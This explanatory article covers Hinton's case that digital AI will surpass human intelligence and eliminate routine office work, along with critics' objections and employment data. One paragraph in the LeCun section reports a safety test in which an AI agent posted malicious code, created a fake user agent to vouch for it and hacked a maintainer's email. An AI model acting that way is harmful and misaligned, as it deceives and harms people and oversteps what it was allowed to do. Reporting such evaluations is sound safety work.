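# Geoffrey Hinton on humans being surpassed by AI and losing their work

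## Who Hinton is and why he thinks digital intelligence will surpass ours

Geoffrey Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a British computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI chatbots. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. It consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network stores what it has learned in these weights. Backpropagation is the standard method for training neural networks. The network produces an answer, and the training program measures the error, then works backwards from output to input to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. It then changes each weight w by −η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error and η is a small step size, and repeats the process with more examples.

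Hinton took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when hardly anyone in AI thought they were promising. He helped introduce backpropagation in the 1980s. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image-recognition network that won over much of the field, as he recalled in an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) credits him above all with the Boltzmann machine, an early network that learns to recognise patterns in data, though Hinton had told the Edinburgh interviewers four months before the prize that it was a great idea "that never worked that well".

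Hinton left Google, where he had worked half-time since 2013, at the end of April 2023, and the news broke on 1 May. He has given slightly different reasons for leaving. In Edinburgh's interview, he said he left "because I was old" and used the occasion to warn people. At the time, he also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without it reflecting on Google, which he thought "has acted very responsibly", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He had also changed his mind about how soon machines would be smarter than people. He used to think this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", he said in a New York Times interview excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, but by May 2023 his tentative figure was 5 to 20 years.

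### Two ways to build a mind

The argument behind that change grew out of work on a more modest problem, which was how to run neural networks on less electricity.

Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so any working machine can run the same program. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper he released in December 2022, Hinton considered giving up that separation and using analog hardware. Analog chips compute with continuously varying electrical quantities, need very little power, and differ slightly from one another. Backpropagation is a poor fit for them because it needs an exact description of the computation it is correcting, so Hinton proposed a substitute with no backward calculation. The network runs forward once on real data and once on fake data, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake data. On the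 paper's small test problems, this did somewhat worse than backpropagation.

A network trained this way would learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip, so its weights would be useless on any other. Hinton called this mortal computation because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. In the paper, he suggested that this might be a reasonable tradeoff for running a huge network on a few watts.

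Five months later, Hinton made the same comparison of hardware and reached the opposite conclusion. The abstract of his Cambridge lecture of 25 May 2023, on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) page, still describes computing on cheap, mortal hardware, but it concludes that large digital systems probably acquire knowledge far better than brains do and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better chatbot, in March 2023. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, who was writing about the Oxford version of the lecture, traces Hinton's "epiphany" to that release. *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event* (Sorensen, 2023) reports that Hinton himself, speaking in Toronto that October, attributed the change to the rapid progress of language models (the programs behind chatbots)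 and to the ease with which digital systems copy themselves and share what they know.

He gave versions of the talk for years, and the core argument barely changed. He gave one to computational linguists in July 2023, under the Cambridge title *Two Paths to Intelligence*, and another as the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* on 19 February 2024.

Hinton's argument starts from the hardware. Digital computers use energy and expensive, precise fabrication to ensure that every chip gives exactly the same result from the same instructions. This lets one set of neural network weights work identically on any number of machines. Hinton calls a neural network that runs on such machines a digital intelligence, as opposed to the biological intelligence of a brain.

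Now put a thousand copies of one network on a thousand machines and give each copy different data. Each uses backpropagation to work out how its own weights ought to change. The machines exchange these proposed changes, average them weight by weight, and all apply the result:

Δw = (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw₁₀₀₀) / 1000

Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has benefited from data that only the other 999 saw. Hinton called the procedure "very democratic" in a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Developers already routinely train large models in roughly this way.

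The averaging works only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Your brain and your neighbour's grew separately, so their connections don't correspond, and the strength of one in your brain would be useless in theirs. People have to pass on knowledge indirectly. The teacher says or does something, and the pupil's brain adjusts until the pupil can do the same. In his abstracts, Hinton describes the same process between two analog computers, with the younger one mimicking the outputs of the older, and remarks that "education is a slow and painful process".

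Hinton sometimes overstates how much copies of a model share what they learn. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he told a conference in May 2023, in a talk covered in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. That is true during training, but the chatbots people were using that spring had weights that stayed fixed between updates, so a conversation with one copy did not change the others.

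A digital network can also outlive every machine it ever ran on, as long as someone has stored the weights. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," Hinton said at the same conference. He grants that brains use less energy, and thinks this was almost unavoidable, because an animal has to run on very little and so its brain has to exploit whatever quirks its own tissue offers. He still concludes that "digital computation is just better", in remarks quoted by Analytics India Magazine. On this view, a rich company can pay for the extra energy, but no amount of money lets two people merge what they know.

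### The rough numbers

Hinton often puts figures on this, most clearly in a July 2025 conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. He said that a sentence carries "of the order of 100 bits", whereas copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits each time they average what they have learned (transcript in Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025).

At one bit per weight, the low end of the range, one round of averaging transfers 10¹² bits, as much as ten billion sentences at 10² bits each. A person saying one sentence every five seconds without stopping would need about 1,600 years to say that many.

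These figures are orders of magnitude at best, and Hinton doesn't treat them as more. In another talk, transcribed in notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, he puts a sentence at a few hundred bits. The abstract of his June 2025 Bristol lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", which is thousands of times less than his own figures imply. A bigger difficulty is that the two kinds of bit aren't alike. A trillion bits of weight changes measures how much the channel carries, much of which may be redundant or noise, while a hundred-bit sentence can call up years of knowledge that the listener already has. The ratio therefore compares bandwidth and is a poor measure of understanding. But even if it overstates the useful difference by a factor of a million, the copies would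 still be ahead by a factor of ten thousand, so the qualitative claim holds even if the figures are very rough.

Hinton also compares chatbots with the brain by size. The biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion, he said in an interview first broadcast in October 2023, in CBS News' *Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). Yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". Elsewhere he has said that chatbots have 2% of the brain's connections, not 1%, and know a thousand times as much as a person. Taken literally, and using the 1% figure, that is 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. Hinton infers that backpropagation is "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections" than whatever the brain does.

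This argument is weaker than the one from copying. It measures knowledge mainly by what people have written down, and leaves out most of what a brain uses its connections for, such as seeing, balancing, and recognising a face in bad light. A living synapse is also more complicated than a single stored number. The size gap may not last. Time wrote in a 2023 profile of Hinton that models could reach 100 trillion connections in under five years.

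### Huszár on copies and backpropagation

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, questioned two of these steps on his blog in 2023. He doubted that parallel copies give digital systems such a large advantage and that backpropagation is better than the way brains learn.

If each copy of a model proposes a change proportional to the slope of its error, then averaging the changes from a thousand copies gives exactly the change a single copy would make after looking at all thousand batches of data. So the copies make learning faster, but they don't get more out of each example, and one machine with enough time would learn the same thing.

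In a comparison with a human being, though, speed is most of what matters, because nobody can live a thousand lives side by side and merge them at the end. In the abstract for a lecture at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person". A fairer comparison for a thousand pooled copies might be a university or a scientific field, where thousands of people also study different things at once and share the results. But they share them slowly, through papers and lectures, and no single member learns all of it. The copies still have an advantage, though a narrower one than the bit-counting suggests. It explains why a chatbot knows so much, but not whether a system that knows more will also think better.

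The doubt about backpropagation is more serious. Hinton claims in his abstracts that it scales much better than any procedure "yet found for analog hardware", which compares it with procedures engineers have invented. Nobody knows what procedure the brain uses, so nobody has compared backpropagation with it directly, and Hinton has to rely on the connection counts. Those leave out the amount of training. A language model reads vastly more text than a person could in a lifetime, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. It could easily be true both that backpropagation stores more knowledge in each connection and that brains learn more from each example.

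If so, which method learns better depends on how much data is available. The digital method should do better where examples are plentiful, as it plainly has with text. The brain's ability to learn from few examples might remain an advantage for longer where data is scarce or slow to collect. Hinton expects the supply to grow. He told the Toronto audience that networks would learn more as developers added video, and that they "could also learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world". His conclusions sometimes sound more certain than he did when the CBS interviewer asked whether AI systems are better at learning than the human mind. He answered, "I think they may be, yes."

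### LeCun on what language models lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has a different objection, which Thompson relayed to Hinton in July 2025 after interviewing LeCun the day before. LeCun argues that language models can't plan and have no world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let them predict what happens next. He also objects that they learn mostly from text, which is a limited record of the world. If LeCun is right, running a thousand copies of a language model doesn't help, because it is the wrong kind of system.

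Hinton replied that AI is "improving on all those fronts". Thompson then brought up *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, in which models built for step-by-step reasoning broke down as logic puzzles got harder. Hinton thought people had drawn "entirely the wrong lesson" from it. Some people also solve the easy puzzles, labour over the medium ones and give up on the hardest almost at once, and we would say they weren't very good at reasoning, rather than that they couldn't reason at all.

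Critics call language models glorified auto-complete because they learn by predicting the next word. Hinton answers that nobody can predict the next word really well without understanding the sentence. He tested this on GPT-4 for CBS with a riddle in which the rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years' time. GPT-4 answered that the blue rooms needed repainting and the yellow ones could be left alone, and added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources. This is a nice result, but one riddle is not strong evidence of understanding.

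The two men are partly arguing about different things. Hinton points to an upward trend, but that can't rule out the ceiling LeCun describes. LeCun's claim that AI "can't plan" can be checked, though, and later evidence counts against it. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described a safety test that the UK AI Security Institute had run on an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's AI. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code, and it hacked the maintainer's email. This involved planning and some working idea of how another person would react.

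LeCun's point about text is harder to dismiss on this evidence, since all of it happened on a computer. He has said that superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost all intellectual work) is decades away, and he expects intelligent machines to bring "a new renaissance for humanity". He and Hinton therefore disagree mostly about when and how such machines will arrive. They also disagree about control. LeCun thinks that people will be able to make the machines do what we want because we built them, and Hinton doesn't.

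### His position in late 2026

Hinton's argument doesn't yield a date, and his estimates have not moved steadily closer. In October 2023 he thought that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". In April 2025 he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with humanlike abilities in all areas, could arrive in ten years or less, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. That July he told Thompson that his "big fear" was superintelligence in 2029, a year he attributed to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In August he told CNN that "a reasonable bet is sometime between five and 20 years" for AGI, in an interview quoted in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). He had given the same range in May 2023, so taken literally, his estimate had moved two years later.

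Some of this comes from the questions, because better reasoning, AGI and superintelligence are different thresholds, and fearing an outcome is different from forecasting it. Hinton also admits that such numbers are rough. When Thompson asked about his estimate of a 20% risk of catastrophe within 20 years, he answered that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

By the autumn of 2026 he sounded more urgent. "Now we're creating alien beings", he told the Guardian in October, adding that "we only have a couple of years to adapt to that" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The Bristol abstract of June 2025 had already described language models as alien beings. The deadline was more striking, though a deadline for adapting is looser than a date for superintelligence. In the same interview he answered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had dismissed all his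 predictions. In November, at the Toronto event where Christiano spoke, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The same month he told Channel 4 News that AI able to build its own successor without human help was close (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

AI has not reached superintelligence, but the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

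## Why he expects routine office work to disappear and plumbing to last

Hinton's argument about jobs begins with AI that is far from superintelligent. It concerns what he calls mundane intellectual labour, or routine mental work such as answering complaint letters, handling calls or preparing legal documents. He made the argument in June 2025 on *The Diary of a CEO*, the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed.

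Hinton thinks AI is more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution than like cash machines, the example people usually bring up against him. When banks installed cash machines, many tellers kept their jobs and moved on to more interesting work. But nobody can have a job digging ditches now, he said, because a machine digs them much better. He expects the same to happen to routine thinking, which he said "is like having strong muscles and it's not worth much anymore".

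For routine office work, Hinton said, "AI is just going to replace everybody". He immediately qualified this, saying that one person with an AI assistant may well do what ten people did before. By that figure, nine in ten of these jobs would disappear if the amount of work stayed the same.

When machines took over heavy labour, people could move into work that used their heads. If machines now take over routine thinking too, Hinton doesn't see what new jobs would be left for most people. He thinks only the highly skilled would still have work that AI couldn't do. In a public conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025, he accepted that AI would create some jobs but expected far fewer than it eliminated, as Fore reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts mass unemployment is on its way* (2025). He also compared forecasting AI to driving in fog. We can see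 a year or two ahead, he told Sanders, but ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen". That is slightly hard to reconcile with what he had told Bartlett in June, when he called huge job displacement "definitely more probable than not".

Hinton thought paralegals and call-centre staff were most at risk. He said paralegals are "not going to be needed for very long", and "If I worked in a call centre, I'd be terrified." Bartlett said the head of a large company, whom he didn't name, had told him that its workforce had shrunk from just over 7,000 to 3,600 and that AI agents could now handle 80% of customer service inquiries. This account is second-hand, and companies also shrink for other reasons.

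In December 2025 Hinton told CNN that AI was "already able to replace jobs in call centers" and would be able to replace many others (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He said the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, going from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working month of 160 hours would require between seven and eight doublings, or a little over four years. But his example was software, and a trend in coding tasks may not hold for phone calls with angry customers.

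Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Hinton gave in October 2026, describes a similar order of events, in which AI first automates tasks that happen mostly on a computer and have clear inputs and outputs, such as junior programming and data analysis. In his own research, Hinton discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, and within minutes it had designed the experiment, run the code and reported the results, which would once have taken a week. He still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant. That judgement came from decades of doing research the slow way, and it is hard to see how the next generation will develop it if AI does all the junior work.

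### Complaint letters and doctors

Hinton's favourite example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Reading a letter and writing a reply used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans the letter into a chatbot and checks its draft, occasionally telling it to make revisions, which takes five minutes. She can answer five times as many letters, so Hinton concludes that the service needs a fifth as many people doing her job. That follows if the number of letters stays the same. He didn't say that the service had let anyone go, and the timings are a secondhand account of one employee's work.

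He makes an exception for health care. "There's almost no limit to how much healthcare people can absorb," he told Bartlett. If AI made doctors five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price, and the doctors would all still have work. He calls such jobs elastic and thinks most jobs aren't.

He is borrowing an idea from economics. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly the quantity people buy rises when the price falls. Suppose that output per worker rises by a factor k, that wages are the only cost, and that the employer passes the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to 1/k of its old level. If e is constant, customers then buy k^e times as much. Each worker now produces k times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

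k^e / k = k^(e−1)

For the niece's fivefold gain, k = 5, this gives:

| Elasticity e | Amount sold, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 6.9 times | 1.4 |

Complaint letters belong near the top of the table. People complain because something went wrong with their treatment, and a cheaper reply doesn't make more things go wrong. (Patients have chatbots too, though. If writing a complaint takes them five minutes instead of an evening, the niece may find herself with a lot more letters.)

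Hinton's health-care example is the row where e = 1, with five times the care for the same total spending. That elasticity is probably too high. In the 1970s the RAND Corporation began a large experiment that gave American families insurance plans that charged them different amounts for care, and the usual estimate from it is an elasticity of about 0.2. People used more care when it was free, but their demand was far from unlimited. With e = 0.2, a fivefold gain in productivity would leave work for little more than a quarter of the doctors. Hinton's claim holds up better in countries that ration care by waiting list, because patients there already want more care than the doctors can provide. Faster doctors would shorten the queue before any of them had to lose a job.

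The formula also overstates future employment because it treats wages as the only cost. Suppose wages are half the cost and the other half doesn't change. A fivefold productivity gain then lowers the price only to 0.6 of its old level. Even at e = 1.2, sales rise by about 85% and employment falls to 0.37 of what it was. If the employer keeps some of the saving as profit, employment falls further.

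The formula stops applying when AI does the whole job. If an occupation has e = 1.2 and AI cuts the human time per case from 25 minutes to one, k is 25 and the formula gives 1.9 times as many workers as at the start. If AI then takes over the last minute, there is no work left for people, however many cases there are. An occupation could therefore grow for years while AI made its workers more productive, then collapse quite quickly once nobody had to check the output.

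How long people will have to check AI's work depends partly on customers. In *‘Godfather of AI’ thinks tech won’t hurt plumbers*, Fontes follows Hinton's forecast for paralegals with a remark by Julian Taylor, senior partner of the law firm Simmons & Simmons, that his clients "don't completely trust" AI and would rather have people on complex, high-stakes work. This is more reassuring for partners than for paralegals, who do much of the routine work. Paralegals may have more hope if demand for legal work is elastic. Many people who need legal help can't afford it, so a large fall in price might bring in many new clients. Hinton's forecast for paralegals depends on legal work being more like complaint letters than like medicine in this respect, but he gave Bartlett no reason to think it is.

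### Why a plumber

Hinton bases his career advice on what AI is still bad at. He told Bartlett it would be "a long time before it's as good at physical manipulation as us", and so "a good bet would be to be a plumber". In Web Summit's *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution*, he also recommends custom carpentry.

Plumbing is hard to automate partly because the work is custom. A factory robot can weld the same seam repeatedly because engineers have arranged for each car body to arrive in the same position. A plumber walks into an unfamiliar bathroom, works out where the pipes run behind the wall, and loosens a corroded nut by feel, knowing that too much force will crack the fitting and flood the flat below. Language models learn from a large body of text, but nobody has a comparable record of how a wrench feels just before a thread strips. A robot gathering its own data has to work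 at the speed of real objects and will break some of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to give a computer an adult's performance at chess than a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move.

Robots are starting to reach ordinary homes. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for household chores, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through tasks it hadn't learned. But tidying a living room is much easier than replacing a valve behind a bath. AI's most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics and software, which require no manual work, so they are poor evidence of how soon a robot could do a plumber's job.

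Bartlett's response to the advice was "Until the humanoid robots show up". Hinton had granted the point a few minutes earlier, when he said superintelligent machines "will get to be better than us at everything". He guessed that day that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, though he allowed that it might take 50. If it arrived in 10 to 20 years, someone who started an apprenticeship at 18 in 2025 would be between 28 and 38, with most of a career left. Factories would have to build the robots first, which takes longer than copying software. But Hinton's argument about copying applies to robots too. Once one robot has learned to free a seized joint, others with the same body can gain the skill by loading the new weights, so the trade's safe period might end abruptly.

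Plumbers could lose some of their advantage sooner. Part of the job is diagnosis, and a householder can already point a phone at a leaking boiler and ask a chatbot what is wrong. AI could also guide a less experienced worker through a repair. A person would still do the physical work, but customers might pay less for a plumber's years of training.

The advice is still sensible for one young person, but it works much less well if everybody takes it. The United States has nearly three million customer service representatives and about half a million plumbers and pipefitters, so if one in six of the first group retrained, the number of plumbers would double. Customers would buy twice as much plumbing only at a lower price. If the price elasticity of demand were 1, the price would have to halve. If it were 0.5, which seems more plausible for something people mostly buy when a pipe leaks, the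 price would have to fall by three quarters, and wages would fall with it. A building boom would help, and so would spreading the newcomers across other trades. Long apprenticeships and licensing rules would also hold wages up, but by keeping most of the displaced office workers out. Hinton remarked at the end of the interview that "plumbers are pretty well paid," which is partly because there aren't very many of them.

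### Whether other work would appear

Economists usually object that this reasoning covers only one occupation at a time. If a health service can answer complaints for a fifth of the cost, it can spend the difference on nurses. Customers who pay less for one thing can spend more on another, which someone has to produce. Economists call the belief in a fixed amount of work the lump-of-labour fallacy, and people have made this mistake during many earlier waves of automation.

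Hinton's health-care example shows that he knows demand can grow, so he isn't quite making that mistake. He claims that AI will do most of the extra work too. At Georgetown, he said of people who lose their jobs, "Any job they might do can be done by AI" (Higgins, *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton’s Conversation on AI*, 2025). He said this would hold "if AI gets as smart as people or smarter", a condition that Combs (2025) also reports in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*.

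A milder objection is that AI takes over tasks without eliminating jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) makes this argument. In CP24's *‘Godfather of AI’ says intellectually mundane jobs will disappear*, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Ontario, similarly expects white-collar jobs to change dramatically without going extinct. That may be true, but workers could still lose their jobs. The niece still has hers, with AI taking over 20 of the 25 minutes she spent on each letter. This is the same fivefold gain as before, so whether her colleagues keep their jobs still depends on the demand for letters.

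A stronger version of the objection concerns new tasks. Technology has repeatedly created work that nobody had thought of, and people did it because machines such as the power loom couldn't. AI that could do all of today's routine office work might still struggle with a task invented last month, because it would have few examples to learn from. Here the argument Hinton gave Bartlett is weaker than the one he gave at Georgetown, because a machine that can do today's mundane work can't necessarily do tomorrow's. To extend his argument to future work, Hinton has to assume that AI will learn new tasks about as fast as the economy invents them, while his opponents have to assume that people will keep a lead long enough to train for the new jobs and earn a living from them. Daley, though mild, doubts that history settles this. "We've never had a technology transition where we've got machines that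 think," he said.

The argument from comparative advantage goes further, because it implies that there will be something worth paying a person to do even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an hour on an AI chip produces 100 reports or 10 lesson plans, and an hour of a person's time produces one of either. Producing a lesson plan takes the chip as long as producing ten reports, but takes the person only as long as producing one. Total output is therefore higher if the chip produces the reports and the person produces the lesson plans.

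Comparative advantage can guarantee people work, but not a wage that anyone could live on. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and a school can use it to get a lesson plan for 20 cents, the school won't pay a person more than 20 cents for the hour it takes to write one. If chips are so scarce that an hour costs $500, the same plan costs $50 and the person can make a decent living. Economists who rely on comparative advantage therefore have to assume that computing power stays expensive compared with what people want to do with it, while Hinton has to assume that it gets cheap.

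Neither assumption matters much where customers want a human being. "We'll always want to see humans perform because we're human," Daley said. Burleigh reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* (2025) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, doesn't think people would want a robot nurse, because human empathy is part of the care. Hinton believes machines can have emotions, but that may not persuade a patient who wants a human nurse. He told Bartlett that a good call-centre agent would need to get bored or irritated with a lonely caller who wanted to chat all day, and that an AI agent that did so would really have the emotion.

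## What has happened to the jobs he named

Hinton made a forecast about radiologists long before he warned paralegals and call-centre staff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years because it would get far more experience. "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," he added, in a passage quoted by Chicago Booth Review.

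Both deadlines have passed, and the profession has grown. Researchers expect the number of radiologists to keep rising, by 26% or more over the next three decades, according to Knowable Magazine. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, notes that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. A doctor who ignored Hinton's advice and began the usual five years of training in 2016 would have finished in 2021 and joined a profession that is now short of staff.

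Hinton was closer to right about the technology. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared, and Knowable Magazine describes AI as matching or exceeding radiologists' performance. But most of these products look for only one thing. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the radiologist Miriam Bredella recalls a demonstration of a system for detecting arm fractures. It found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the other bone, because its developers hadn't trained it on that bone. A radiologist reading the same image has to notice everything, including problems nobody asked about.

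Reading images also takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, according to Gans. They spend the rest supervising scans, deciding which scan a patient needs, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading, each radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many patients, so hospitals would need a third fewer radiologists for the same number of patients. That would be a large cut, but the profession would survive it, and a 50% rise in demand would cancel it out.

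### What he took back

Hinton has revisited the forecast at least twice. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business. He now expected doctors and AI to read scans together.

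This explanation doesn't justify the advice, because a forecast about image analysis is a reason to stop training radiologists only if they do little else. Gans similarly argues that Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could diagnose from images, but that whether hospitals should stop training people depended on many things outside that expertise.

He conceded more in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), where he called his forecast "a bad prediction" and said he had been "way early". He admitted that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student, a qualified doctor who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that consisted of interpreting scans. He had also overlooked that doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper.

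Hinton has given up his timing and the idea that the whole job would disappear, but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few tricky ones. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists, he said, "I don't know for sure."

His point about demand is plausible, but it is far from clear that radiology has grown because scans got cheaper. The number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*, and for much of that period AI can't have saved hospitals much money. An ageing population needs more scans whatever they cost. Radiologists' time hasn't become cheap either, since their average income was 48% higher in 2025 than in 2015, by the figures Gans quotes.

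Gans thinks the experience of radiologists should make us more confident about other jobs, because their work looked unusually easy to automate and they are thriving. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* takes the opposite view. Radiology might be a special case because regulators require new approval when a developer retrains a model, and insurers worry that one faulty model could harm many patients. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about phone bills faces much less resistance from regulators and insurers.

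### Official figures for four occupations

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for radiologists and the three other occupations in Hinton's forecasts and career advice. It has no separate category for call-centre workers, so the nearest match is customer service representatives, some of whom work in shops and offices.

| Occupation | Jobs | Annual pay | Projected change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
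| Radiologists | 31,960 (2023) | $353,960, mean (2023) | +3% to +5% (2024–34) |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 (2025) | $44,770, median (2025) | −5% (2025–35) |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 (2024) | $61,010, median (2024) | 0% (2024–34) |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | about 500,000 (2024) | about $63,000, median (2024) | about +4% (2024–34) |

The projection for radiologists is a range because outlets that repeat the Bureau's figure disagree. Wagedex's *Radiologists* gives 2.7% and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* gives 5%. News stories also quote much higher pay, such as an average of $571,000 in 2025, but that average comes from a survey that included only about 177 radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*.

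Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, not the radiologic technologists who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a November 2026 commentary by Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, describes a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. This shortage is sometimes used to judge his forecast, although it concerns a different job.

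Of the four occupations, only customer service is clearly shrinking. The Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* ranks it third in projected job losses, behind cashiers and general office clerks. An earlier edition of the Bureau's *Customer Service Representatives* page counted 2,982,900 jobs in 2022 and projected a loss of 162,700 over ten years. By 2025 the count had fallen by about 317,000, or 11%, nearly twice the projected loss in less than a third of the time. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, because the Bureau revises its methods.

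AI may well have contributed, but we can't tell from these totals how much. Companies were already moving calls abroad and pushing customers towards websites and apps, and the Bureau expected a decline anyway. Median pay rose by 13% between May 2023 and 2025, which could mean that employers still want these workers or that the worst-paid jobs disappeared first.

It is too early to tell whether Hinton was right about paralegals, who he said in June 2025 wouldn't be needed for very long. The Bureau's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* page projects almost no growth, a gain of 600 jobs in ten years. A newer count, republished in Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, found 392,880 jobs even without the self-employed, but it can't test his forecast because it dates from May 2025, a month before he made it.

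The figures also do not show that AI has made plumbing a better career choice. Demand for manual work can fall for ordinary economic reasons. British vacancies in construction, installation and maintenance were still depressed in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *AI is creating a two-speed jobs market in the UK, Indeed says* (2026).

### Fewer beginners, but no fall in total employment

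*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives a more detailed picture, using payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It follows the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could help with or take over each task. An exposed occupation is one in which current AI can do a large share of the tasks.

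Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

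Total employment at these firms nevertheless rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The sums aren't mysterious. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them had jobs in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall there removes at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6% of all the jobs in the sample. Growth elsewhere easily hides a loss of that size.

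Firms could also end up with fewer young workers without dismissing anyone. Someone who started at 23 in 2022 was 27 by 2026 and no longer counted as a young worker. If the firm hired fewer 23-year-olds after 2022, its youngest group shrank even though everyone already there kept their job. This fits the finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that hiring of young people in exposed occupations fell, while the rate at which workers left or lost their jobs didn't rise.

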